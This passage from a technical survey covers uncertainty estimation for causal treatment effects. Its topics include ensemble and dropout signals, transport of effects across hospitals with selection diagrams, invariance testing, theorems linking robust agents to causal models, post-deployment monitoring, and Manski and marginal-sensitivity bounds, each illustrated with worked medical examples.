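Effect estimates from other kinds of model have the same problem. BART, the tree-based method in the heart-failure study, predicts a constant beyond the range of its data. In simulations with 500 cases, *Inference at the data's edge* (2024) found that BART's 95% intervals for the conditional effect contained the true effect too rarely where overlap was poor. Intervals from Gaussian processes, which put a prior directly on smooth functions, contained it more than 95% of the time there because they grew wide. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with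 applications to causal inference* (2022) combines the two methods by attaching a Gaussian process to each end point of the trees, so that intervals widen with distance from the data. The paper acknowledges that "extrapolation always requires a leap of faith". When the model can defer to a competent doctor, intervals that are too wide are a safer error than intervals that are too narrow, but their width still depends on the prior.

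Would it be better to measure directly how unusual a case is? *Position* (2026) argues for including such an estimate, partly because the usual entropy-based measure of disagreement has a ceiling set by the number of models. With K models it cannot exceed log K, so a slightly odd case and a wildly odd one may get the same score. (The variance V(x) has no such ceiling, though it can still fail to rise.)

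A model can still be right about unusual cases. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a classifier with a single input. It will do well on extreme values it has never seen if its training data lies near the boundary between the classes, but it will do badly in the middle if it trained only on the extremes. They propose a prior that changes with the new case, and learn how to adjust the uncertainty from small resampled data sets that imitate possible shifts. Their method was more accurate than three distance-based methods on six image tasks, but they did not apply it to treatment effects.

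### Tests since 2025

Uncertainty is good enough for deciding when to abstain if it ranks cases correctly, with higher uncertainty where errors are larger. In *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks*, Doyle (2025) tested whether uncertainty does this for effect estimates under covariate shift, using three simulated data sets with two or three features each. He computed the rank correlation between uncertainty and the absolute error of the estimated effect, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 a useless one.

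| Simulated shift | Ensemble of five networks | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Moderate | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Mild | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Disagreement within the ensemble was an excellent signal of error under the strong shift but useless under the weaker ones. Doyle's explanation is that the five networks converged to nearly the same function there, so their remaining differences had little to do with their errors. Dropout always injects some randomness, which gave a weaker but steadier signal of error.

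Doyle biased the sampling of same-sex twin records to create a shift, and the correlation between uncertainty and error for dropout was then 0.90. It was already 0.78 before he added the bias, and he warns that this data has little noise, which may explain the high figure. But the same kind of uncertainty was poor at identifying the unfamiliar twins. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar case, it was higher for the unfamiliar one only 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation with error is more relevant to deciding when to abstain.

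Doyle also split the dropout variance by where in the network it arises. Variance from the layers that encode the patient's features tracked error better than the total variance did under both the strong shift (0.53 against 0.45) and the moderate one (0.34 against 0.21). He suggests collecting data from more varied patients when variance is high in those layers, and more outcomes from familiar patients when it is high in the later layers. Nobody has yet shown that following this advice reduces the error.

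Besides ranking cases by uncertainty, 95% intervals should contain the true effect 95% of the time. Even without a shift, their coverage is often slightly lower. On the infant-health data, *B-SLIM* (2026) reports that intervals from a Bayesian causal forest, a relative of BART, covered 91.4% of the true effects, and those from its own method covered 93.0%.

Effects that unfold over time are harder. *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) tests predictions of a patient's average outcome under a planned sequence of treatments. The paper calls the dropout intervals of its strongest competitor "severely overconfident". They did not widen as the plan grew longer, and in one setting they became narrower. The paper's own model is a network trained in advance on many simulated causal systems. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true average about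 90% of the time. Those intervals also allow for outcome noise, so they should contain the average more than 95% of the time, and the shortfall is larger than it looks. Coverage was furthest from 95%, in both directions, in data sets where no recorded patient had followed the planned sequence.

Networks trained in advance can also give poor intervals. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Mourao, Hajage and colleagues, 2026) tested another such network, CausalPFN, on data simulated from a clinical trial, with overlap guaranteed and no hidden confounding. With 200 patients, its 95% intervals covered the true average effect in 76.3% of simulations, compared with 94.5% for a plain logistic regression with resampling and 76.8% for a comparison that ignored confounding. Correcting for CausalPFN's bias raised its coverage only to 84.7%, so its intervals were also too narrow.

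Results for ordinary prediction are similarly mixed. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) measured how an ensemble's uncertainty changed on shifted data. On Adult, a standard benchmark, disagreement among its members rose only from 0.027 to 0.031. The estimated outcome noise fell by more, so total uncertainty dropped from 0.291 to 0.253. A system that abstained when total uncertainty was high would have abstained less often on the shifted cases. On another data set, disagreement more than doubled, from 0.007 to 0.017.

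Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ensembles were clearly better than a single network at detecting images from very different sources. But a single network was highly competitive at choosing which images to abstain on, since its class probabilities already flag many hard images. The result about abstaining probably doesn't carry over to treatment effects. If a patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without treatment, the outcome is very uncertain, but the effect of treatment may be known to be zero.

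Such uneven results are a good reason to test the warning signal on one's own data before relying on it. An analyst can remove a recognisable group from the training data, as Jesson and colleagues did with the unmarried mothers, and check whether disagreement rises for that group and is highest where the errors are largest. With real records, the analyst can check predictions only for the treatments people received, but a signal that fails even this limited test should not be used to decide who gets a recommendation.

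### Hidden confounding

None of this detects hidden confounding. In the earlier drug example with the symptom unrecorded, overlap looks fine, and models fitted to enough patients would agree closely on the wrong effect. Jesson and colleagues (2021) explain that the hidden factor adds unexplained variation to the outcomes. But without further assumptions, nobody can tell how much of that variation comes from confounding and how much is harmless noise.

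A network whose training includes simulated systems with hidden confounders is a partial exception. *Do-PFN* (2025) reports that its network gives suitably wide intervals when an unrecorded confounder leaves the effect unidentified, and slightly too wide ones when the effect is identified. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) counts the extra width as a fault and leaves the network out of its analysis for that reason. The extra width is wasted if an analyst has good grounds to rule out hidden confounding. Otherwise some extra width is right, but the amount depends on how often and how strongly the developers simulated confounding, and an analyst cannot tell from a hospital's records whether they chose well.

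## Moving a causal model to a changed environment

A hospital may adopt a model built at another hospital that has younger patients, different nursing or a different way of recording symptoms. Each of these differences changes only one equation of the structural causal model, or the noise in that equation. The equations for whatever the two hospitals have in common still hold, so the practical problem is identifying those equations.

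### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, mark the differences between two populations on a causal graph called a selection diagram. Wherever a variable's equation or noise might differ, they add a square node S with an arrow into that variable. Leaving out an arrow assumes that the mechanism is the same in both populations, and transferring results from one to the other depends on these assumptions. If every variable gets an arrow, the analyst can't use a trial from one population to draw conclusions about the other and has to start again there.

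Their leading example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. S points to age but not to the outcome, so the effect at each age is the same in both cities. The outcomes under treatment x in New York then follow from the transport formula,

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z),

where z is the age group, P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York. The trial supplies the outcomes at each age, and New York supplies only the share of people of each age.

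Suppose a treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.30 in the young and lowers it by 0.10 in the old. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are young, the average effect there is 0.7 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.10 = +0.18. If 20% of people in New York are young, the average effect there is 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.10 = −0.02. The treatment helps on average in Los Angeles and does slight harm in New York, although each age group responds identically in both cities. The calculation also needs a kind of overlap, because a trial that enrolled no old people could not have provided the −0.10 estimate.

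### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

Reweighting cannot correct for a change in the outcome mechanism. Suppose hospitals in New York give old patients extra care that changes the effect in that group from −0.10 to +0.05. The true average effect is then 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = +0.10, but the formula still returns −0.02. The diagram should have had an arrow from S to recovery, but we could not detect this mistake from the trial or New York's age statistics.

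Choosing the wrong variable for z can also make the prediction wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language proficiency, which correlates with age but has no effect on the outcome. Suppose 80% of the young and 20% of the old in Los Angeles pass a language test. The average effect is then about +0.26 among those who pass and +0.05 among those who fail. If New York had the same ages as Los Angeles but better schools, so that 90% pass, reweighting by test result would give +0.24 instead of the correct +0.18. If New York is only 20% young and each age group passes at the same rate as in Los Angeles, reweighting gives +0.12, but the right answer is −0.02.

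If age is unrecorded, the analyst cannot tell from the data which of these situations holds. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any distribution of treatment, outcome and z that could arise when z is only a proxy could also arise when z is a real cause like age. The analyst therefore needs to know why the populations differ as well as by how much.

The formula changes again if the treatment affects z, for example when z is a blood marker on the path from a drug to a disease. If the populations differ only in how the marker responds to the drug, and no hidden factor affects both drug and marker, the weights become P*(z | x), the distribution of marker levels among people in the new population who took the drug.

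For more complicated diagrams, Pearl's do-calculus provides three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·). An effect is transportable if these rules can rewrite it so that no term contains both do(·) and S. The terms with do(·) can then be estimated from the trial, and the terms with S from ordinary records of the new population. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a complete algorithm, meaning that it returns a formula whenever the diagram permits one. Its answer depends on the diagram being correct, and Pearl and Bareinboim concede that drawing such a diagram takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for a single population.

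### A range instead of a number

If S may point to the outcome, the effect in the new population is no longer identified. An analyst who can put a bound on the size of the change can still calculate a range for the effect.

Such a change often happens because an unrecorded trait alters people's response to treatment and is more common in one population. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (Asiaee, Pal and Huling, 2026) shows that, if the effect varies linearly with the trait, the error of the reweighted estimate equals the trait's strength (how much it changes the effect) times its imbalance (how much it differs between the populations). Suppose carriers of some gene gain 0.30 less from the treatment than other people, and make up 15% of each age group in Los Angeles and 25% in New York. The estimate of −0.02 is then too high by 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. An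 analyst who knows only that the strength is at most 0.30 and the imbalance at most 0.10, in either direction, should report a range from −0.05 to +0.01.

Such limits are guesses, but recorded variables can suggest how wide to make them. Age changes the effect by 0.40, and the share of young people differs by 0.50 between the cities. The product, 0.20, accounts for the whole drop from +0.18 to −0.02. An unrecorded trait as important as age could therefore shift the New York effect by up to 0.20 in either direction, putting it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.18.

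*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) limits the change in outcomes directly, whatever its cause. Among people with the same features and the same treatment, each outcome must be between 1/Λ and Λ times as common in the new population as in the trial. To find the upper end of the range of possible treatment effects, the algorithm sorts the trial outcomes and moves as much probability as Λ allows towards the best outcomes for treated people and the worst outcomes for untreated people. For the lower end, it does the reverse.

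Suppose 60% of treated and 42% of untreated people recover in a trial, and there are no features to adjust for. With Λ = 1.2, recovery in the new population could be between 52% and 67% with treatment and between 35% and 50% without it, so the effect lies between about +2 and +32 percentage points. The range first includes zero at Λ ≈ 1.22. An analyst who reports this tipping point doesn't have to choose a Λ, but readers still have to judge whether a 22% change is plausible.

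In simulations with an unrecorded trait, an ordinary 95% bootstrap interval for the reweighted effect contained the true effect only about 70% of the time. Coverage was even lower in larger trials, because the interval narrowed around the wrong value. Allowing Λ = 1.4 raised coverage to 98% but widened the intervals from about 0.8 to 1.4.

A similar calculation can put an upper bound on a predictor's error in a setting with no data. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, fit a neural network for each mechanism. If the selection diagram shows that two settings share a mechanism, their networks for that mechanism share weights. The algorithm then searches among the models that fit all the existing data for the one that maximizes the predictor's error in the new setting.

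One of their simulated examples compares three predictors in two settings that supply data and a new one that does not:

| The predictor uses | Error, setting 1 | Error, setting 2 | Error, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the outcome and an unstable marker | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes of the outcome only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A consequence of the outcome with a stable mechanism | 3% | 5% | 4% |

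The predictor that had been the most accurate does worst in the new setting, and the search found a setting, compatible with the same data and diagram, where this predictor's error would be 90%. In the table, predicting from a stable consequence worked much better than predicting only from causes, which is evidence against the common advice to use only causes.

Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested image classifiers on coloured handwritten digits, where colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in another. When the relationship between colour and label could change in the new setting, worst-case error was about 95% for ordinary training and 65% for a method designed to find invariant predictors. Guessing would give 50%. Their own method, which retrains repeatedly against the worst case, reduced the error to about 25%, the same as a classifier given no colour information.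 They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because only their method receives the causal diagram.

### Testing for invariance across environments

These calculations all assume the selection diagram is correct. Data from several hospitals or experiments can test part of it. If nothing has interfered with the outcome's mechanism, the distribution of the outcome given its direct causes should be the same in every hospital or experiment.

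*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns this into a procedure. For each set of candidate predictors, the procedure tests whether a model with the same coefficients and noise distribution fits every environment. It identifies as causes only the variables that appear in every set that passes. The true set of causes passes with high probability, so a variable that is not a cause is rarely identified as one.

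In gene-knockout data, for example, the activity of one gene varied more in experiments that disabled other genes than in undisturbed cells. The difference was no longer significant after the analysis accounted for a second gene's activity, so the second gene is a plausible cause of the first gene's activity. This inference doesn't require knowing what each experiment disturbed, provided that none of them changed the first gene's own mechanism.

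That proviso is a serious limitation here, because users most need to detect a change in the outcome mechanism. If the mechanism did change between environments, even the true causes should fail the test. If every set fails, the analyst has a warning, but a wrong set may happen to pass.

Passing the test also means little if the environments barely differ, because every set of variables then passes and the method identifies no causes. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) stresses that the test covers only the environments in the data. For example, a relation that held in five hospitals can still fail in a sixth.

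Evidence on whether invariant predictors work better in practice is mixed. In gene experiments, *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) found that invariant predictors made less severe mistakes than a model fitted to the pooled data when an intervention changed a predictor that was not a cause. But *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary training frequently beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. Often the data do not identify the invariant set of predictors, or that set omits useful ones. In the paper's skin cancer example, a model restricted to the causes of the disease leaves out a symptom that might appear in the same way in the new population.

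A few outcomes from the new population can be enough to decide whether to use that symptom. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed is roughly the logarithm of the number of candidate models divided by Δ, where Δ is the gap in expected squared error between the best model and the others. No algorithm can reliably succeed with many fewer. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 requires about a hundred outcomes, while ordinary cross-validation may need about 1/Δ², or ten thousand. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new population is very different.

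### What robust behaviour implies

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with change must have learned a causal model, even if it was trained only to cope with change. The paper measures coping by regret, the expected utility an agent loses by not making the best decision. If the agent's regret is at most δ under a large enough set of shifts, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility.

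The theorem assumes the following:

- The agent makes one decision, which does not affect the environment variables that determine the utility. Classification fits this, but most control tasks do not.
- No single policy is best in every environment.
- The shifts include every local intervention, meaning one that changes a variable by a rule depending only on its own value, and every random mixture of these. They can act on variables the agent never sees.
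- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- The environment variables include all their common causes, and whoever reconstructs the model knows these variables and the utility function.

The result also excludes finely tuned environments, in which a variable can change without affecting expected utility. These make up a vanishingly small share of all environments.

The proof treats the agent as an instrument and looks for the point at which it changes its mind. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for an infection. Treating is better than not treating by 1 unit if the infection is present and worse by 1 unit if it is absent. The unknown quantity is p, the probability of infection when someone forces exposure to a germ. Offer the agent a mixture: with probability q the exposure happens, and otherwise an intervention guarantees that there is no infection. The expected advantage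 of treating is

q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1,

which is zero at q = 1/(2p). If an optimal agent starts treating at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. Suppose a second series of questions, with exposure prevented, gives a switching point of 0.833, so that the probability of infection is 0.6. The two probabilities differ, so exposure causes infection. Repeating this for every variable recovers the whole graph and its probabilities.

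An agent with regret of up to δ may switch at slightly the wrong point, anywhere that 2pq − 1 lies between −δ and δ. The inferred probability then falls between p/(1 + δ) and p/(1 − δ). For δ = 0.05, that is 0.76 to 0.84 with exposure and 0.57 to 0.63 without it, so the causal arrow is still clear. For δ = 0.15, the ranges are 0.70 to 0.94 and 0.52 to 0.71, which overlap, so the arrow may go undetected. In general, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the weakest arrows are the first to become undetectable. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse result that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies whose regret grows in proportion to the model's error.

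No training method can therefore avoid the limits on learning a causal graph. If the training data fit both A→B and B→A, and no further assumption separates them, no algorithm can use that data to train an agent that is robust to every shift on A and B.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the idea to agents that act over many steps. Here the environment stays fixed and the goals vary. The agent must be able to pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices between pairs of goals then reveal P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

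√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11. For a rare event with P = 0.01, it is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. A competent agent may therefore have learned almost nothing about rare events, including disasters. An agent that optimizes only for the next step need not learn any of these probabilities.

The team tested this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the reconstructed model still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

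Under this later theorem, the agent needs less causal knowledge. The theorem assumes a fully observed environment whose probabilities never change, so it doesn't cover mechanism shift. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan perfectly for any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables affects the other. If someone intervened on one of them, the agent would need to know which affects the other.

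Both theorems give a user limited assurance because they assume that the agent has low regret under every shift, which is hard to verify. A tester would need to know the best decision under every shift, and that already requires a causal model. Tests on a handful of shifts support a much weaker conclusion. Both theorems are also about information in the agent's policy, and they don't establish that the agent represents a causal model internally or uses one when it decides.

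The 2024 theorem is also of limited use for deciding when to defer to a human. It implies that an agent with a badly wrong causal model will have high regret under some shift, but it gives no way to identify that shift or the part of the model that is wrong. The agent also gets no signal when the shift arrives. Reconstructing the model from the agent's decisions would not help, because the reconstruction would contain the same errors.

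### Monitoring after deployment

Finding the faulty part therefore requires data from the new environment. If the share of young patients falls from 70% to 20%, the hospital can see this at admission and reweight its estimates immediately. A change in how patients respond to treatment does not alter the model's inputs, so it will not increase disagreement between models or trigger a rule for asking for help in unfamiliar states. It appears only in outcomes. If doctors judge recovery after 90 days, they will treat patients under the old model for three months before they see any evidence of the change.

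Even then, outcomes exist only for the actions people took. Suppose the model predicts these recovery rates:

| | Treated | Untreated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 50% | +0.30 |
| Old | 40% | 50% | −0.10 |

The hospital follows the model, treating the young and leaving the old untreated. Better nursing then raises the recovery rate young patients would have without treatment to 80%, the same as their rate with it. The treatment no longer helps the young, but the monitoring data still match the model's prediction that 80% of treated young patients recover. Likewise, if a new formulation made the treatment good for the old, the hospital could not detect this from its outcomes, because no old patients receive the treatment.

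The remedy is to keep some variation in treatment. If the hospital leaves a random 5% of 1,000 young patients untreated, the model predicts about 25 recoveries among those 50, with a standard deviation of 3.5. After the change in nursing there would be about 40, more than four standard deviations higher. Detecting a rise of only 10 percentage points with 80% probability would take about 200 untreated patients, and so about 4,000 young patients in all at the same 5% rate. If the model is still right, however, withholding treatment from 50 young patients loses about 15 recoveries. It therefore makes more sense to randomize patients for whom the predicted effect is close to zero, although that leaves the model's confident recommendations unchecked.

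A new site sometimes already has outcome data for untreated patients. *Transfer Learning for Meta-analysis Under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses outcomes from placebo patients at the target site to anchor estimates carried over from trials elsewhere. In the nursing example, placebo outcomes would reveal the change, but they would not reveal one that affected only treated patients.

The analyst can also use the invariance test to monitor a deployed model, treating the months before and after deployment as two environments. The analyst compares each variable's distribution given its direct causes across the two periods, and a difference suggests that S should point to that variable. Frequent testing needs a stricter cutoff, because a weekly test at the 5% level would raise two or three false alarms a year.

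Even when the mechanism stays the same, Pearl and Bareinboim warn, the relation between two variables can change because the confounding between them changed. In the earlier drug example, if a hospital trusted the 74% survival rate in the records and gave the drug to everyone, survival among those taking it would drop to 25%. The drug and the patients would be the same, but the model would have been wrong from the beginning.

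## Bounds on effects that the data cannot pin down

When an effect is not identified, an analyst can still use the data to rule out some values and report the range that remains. The width of that range depends on what the analyst assumes about hidden confounding, and a useful starting point is to assume nothing about it.

### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose 60% of the patients in a hospital's records received a treatment, and 80% of those treated recovered, compared with 50% of the untreated. The recovery rates differ by 30 percentage points, but if doctors chose whom to treat using information they never recorded, the treatment's average effect could be quite different.

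Treated patients who recovered make up 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of everyone. Nobody knows how the untreated 40% would have done with treatment. If everyone were treated, the recovery rate would therefore lie between 48%, if none of that 40% recovered, and 88%, if all of them did. By the same reasoning, the recovery rate with nobody treated lies between 20% and 80%. The average effect of treatment is therefore at least 0.48 − 0.80 = −0.32 and at most 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68.

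Such ranges are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) give the two ranges for the recovery rates and show that narrowing them requires further assumptions. For a yes-or-no outcome, the resulting range for the effect is always exactly 1 wide and includes zero, because we observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient, so Manski bounds alone can never justify treating or not treating.

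Manski bounds do avoid the serious error in the earlier drug example, where the analyst who had no data on the symptom estimated an effect of +42 points instead of −15. About 29% of those patients took the drug, so the bounds run from about −30 to +70 points and include the true effect.

Assuming that the treatment harms nobody raises the lower bound from −0.32 to 0, which only restates the assumption. But the assumption also has an implication that a trial could test: at least 68% of patients would recover if everyone were treated, because 68% of all patients in the records recovered.

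### Who benefits, even after a perfect trial

A large randomized trial removes the confounding and identifies the average effect, but it leaves another question open. Suppose 70% recover with treatment and 40% without. The average effect is 0.30, and both of these populations would produce that result:

| Type of patient | Population with least harm | Population with most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 40% | 10% |
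| Recovers only with treatment | 30% | 60% |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0% | 30% |
| Recovers in neither case | 30% | 0% |

Writing p₁ and p₀ for the two recovery rates, Tian and Pearl show that the share of people who benefit satisfies

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share who benefit ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

Here that is 30% to 60%. The share harmed is the share who benefit minus 0.30, so it lies between 0% and 30%.

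How much the hospital could gain by deferring to a doctor depends on which population it has, and the trial cannot show which. In the population with least harm, 70% would recover if everyone were treated, and no doctor could improve on that. In the population with most harm, a doctor who could recognise the patients the treatment harms could get everyone to recover.

Ordinary records, even confounded ones, can narrow the range. Suppose that outside the trial, doctors treat half of the same kind of patients, and 90% of the treated and 70% of the untreated recover, or 80% overall. If everyone were treated, only 70% would recover. At least 10% of patients must therefore recover only without treatment, which means at least 40% benefit from it. The upper limit stays at 60%. The records help because doctors' choices contain information about who responds, which randomization deliberately removes.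 *Probabilities of Causation* (2022), a later paper on the role of observational data, studies how much such records can be expected to narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows it further when an analyst knows part of the causal graph.

If the treatment harms nobody, exactly 30% of people benefit. But the records just described contradict that assumption, provided the trial and the records cover the same population.

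The same reasoning applies to questions about a past case. For a patient who took the treatment in the trial and recovered, the probability that they would not have recovered without it lies between 0.3/0.7 = 43% and 0.6/0.7 = 86%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness if it more than doubles the risk. Without confounding, more than doubling the risk guarantees a probability above one half that the illness would not have occurred without the exposure, but a smaller increase doesn't rule this out. In this trial, treatment multiplies the recovery rate by only 1.75, and the probability could still be as high as 86%.

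### Limiting the hidden confounding

Manski bounds allow for any amount of hidden confounding, however implausible. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, sets a limit Γ on it. Let e(x) be the propensity given the recorded features, and e(x, u) the propensity given the hidden factors u as well. The model assumes that

1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u)/(1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x)/(1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ,

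so that learning the hidden factors would change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ. (Some papers write Λ for Γ.) Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. If half of the patients with certain features receive treatment, the odds are 1, and Γ = 2 allows true odds between 0.5 and 2, or true propensities between 1/3 and 2/3.

To get bounds on the effect, we need to turn this limit on treatment into a limit on outcomes. Bayes' theorem does so. Among patients with the same features, the factor by which knowing Y¹ changes the odds of treatment equals

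P(Y¹ = y | treated) / P(Y¹ = y | untreated).

This ratio must also lie between 1/Γ and Γ, so each outcome under treatment must be at least 1/Γ times and at most Γ times as common among the untreated as among the treated. The earlier limit Λ on how far outcomes differ between a trial and a new population had the same form.

Take patients with a propensity of 0.5, of whom 80% recover if treated and 50% if untreated, and let Γ = 2. Among the treated, 20% fail to recover. Had the untreated received treatment, between 10% and 40% of them would have failed to recover, so between 60% and 90% would have recovered. (The same limit on recoveries gives 40% to 160%, which adds nothing.) Each group is half of the patients, so with everyone treated the recovery rate would be between

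0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70 and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85.

If nobody were treated, it would be between 0.375 and 0.625. The effect therefore lies between 0.70 − 0.625 = 0.075 and 0.85 − 0.375 = 0.475.

These bounds are sharp, meaning they contain only effects that some model could produce while matching both the data and the assumed Γ. A range that is valid but not sharp contains the true effect if Γ is right, but also includes values that the data rule out.

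### Why simpler bounds are too wide

Several earlier methods give valid bounds that are not sharp. They work with weights. A treated patient with a true propensity of 1/3 stands for three similar patients, two of whom went untreated, and so gets a weight of 3. With a true propensity of 2/3, the weight is 1.5. In general the weights for treated patients lie between

1 + (1/e(x) − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/e(x) − 1).

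To get the highest possible recovery rate, the simpler calculation gives every patient who recovered the largest weight and every other patient the smallest:

(0.8 × 3) / (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) = 0.89.

Reversing the weights gives 0.67. The same steps give 0.33 to 0.67 for untreated patients, so the effect lies between 0.67 − 0.67 = 0 and 0.89 − 0.33 = 0.56.

These weights contradict the records. Half of the patients with these features received treatment, so the treated patients' weights must average 2. In the calculation that gave 0.89, they average 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.7. If patients who did not recover have a weight of 1.5, those who recovered can have a weight of at most 2.125, which brings the average to 2 and the recovery rate to 0.85, as in the sharp calculation.

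The gap between the two methods grows with Γ:

| Γ | Simpler bounds | Sharp bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 to 0.46 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.56 | 0.075 to 0.475 |
| 2.5 | −0.10 to 0.62 | 0 to 0.51 |
| 3 | −0.18 to 0.67 | −0.07 to 0.53 |
| No limit | −1 to 1 | −0.35 to 0.65 |

With no limit on Γ, the sharp bounds become the Manski bounds, while the simpler bounds exclude nothing. If a system defers whenever the range includes zero, its decision can depend on which bounds it uses. At any Γ from 2 to just below 2.5, it would refer this patient to a doctor under the simpler bounds but recommend treatment under the sharp ones.

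*Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) shows that for average effects the simpler bounds can be too wide by any factor. In its example, doctors treat at random with probability one half, and a recorded feature with variance σ² predicts the outcome up to noise with variance 1. With Γ = 2, the average outcome under treatment must lie within 0.27 of its estimate, but the simpler method gives a margin of at least 0.27√(σ² + 1). If the feature explains 90% of the variation in outcomes, this margin is more than three times too wide. The excess arises because the simpler method allows that patients with high values of the feature had a 2/3 chance of treatment and the rest a 1/3 chance, even though the records show a chance of one half for both groups.

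Dorn and Guo prove that each bound requires only one check to rule out every such contradiction, rather than a separate check for each of the infinitely many functions of the features. The weighted treated patients must match the whole population on one quantile of the outcome, predicted from the features. Poor estimates of this quantile make the bounds wider than necessary but, given enough data, never too narrow.

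### Adding disagreement between models

The calculations above assume that the propensity and the recovery rates are known. In practice a model estimates them, and its estimates may be worthless for an unfamiliar patient. The bounds are then worthless too, with no sign that anything is wrong.

In their 2021 paper, Jesson and colleagues combine the bounds with the disagreement between networks described earlier. Their method works as follows:

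1. Train an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts the propensity and the full distribution of outcomes under each action. The distribution is a mixture of several bell curves, because a hidden factor can split patients into groups with different typical outcomes.
2. For a new patient, draw outcomes from one network's distribution and sort them. To find the highest possible average, give the largest weight to all outcomes above some cutoff and the smallest weight to the rest, and try each cutoff in turn. The lowest average comes from the reverse.
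3. Subtract to get that network's lower and upper bounds on the effect.
4. Report the mean of the lower bounds minus two standard deviations, and the mean of the upper bounds plus two standard deviations.

For example, suppose four networks give lower bounds of 0.09, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.06 for one patient. The mean is 0.075 and the standard deviation is about 0.011, so the reported lower end is about 0.05 and the system can recommend treatment. For a second patient, the lower bounds are 0.20, −0.05, 0.13 and 0.02. The mean is the same, but the standard deviation is about 0.097 and the reported lower end is −0.12, so the system should defer.

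One interval thus accounts for unfamiliar patients, missing overlap and hidden confounding. As with any ensemble, however, the members may agree where they have no data. Jesson and colleagues call their bounds tight, but they prove only that the bounds converge to the simpler ones. An analyst could apply the last step to sharp bounds instead. Marmarelis, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2024), in *Ensembled Prediction Intervals for Causal Outcomes Under Hidden Confounding*, use Γ differently and reweight the ensemble members themselves to get intervals for one person's outcome.

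### Estimating the sharp bounds for each patient

The B-Learner, which Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *B-Learner*, introduced, estimates sharp bounds on the conditional effect. It adapts the average-effect bounds of *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (2021). For outcomes measured on a scale, the highest possible average for untreated patients, had they received treatment, is

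ρ⁺ = (1/Γ) × (average among the treated) + (1 − 1/Γ) × (average of the top 1/(Γ + 1) of the treated).

With Γ = 2, this is halfway between the ordinary average and the average of the top third. In the worked case, 80% recover, so everyone in the top third does, and ρ⁺ is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9, as before.

The B-Learner builds an artificial outcome for each patient, because plugging estimates directly into the formula would carry any error in ρ⁺ into the bound. For the upper bound under treatment, the artificial outcome is the estimated ρ⁺ if the patient was untreated, and the actual outcome plus a correction for error in the estimated ρ⁺ if the patient was treated. A second model then predicts these artificial outcomes from the features. To avoid overfitting, the estimates for each patient come from models trained only on other patients.

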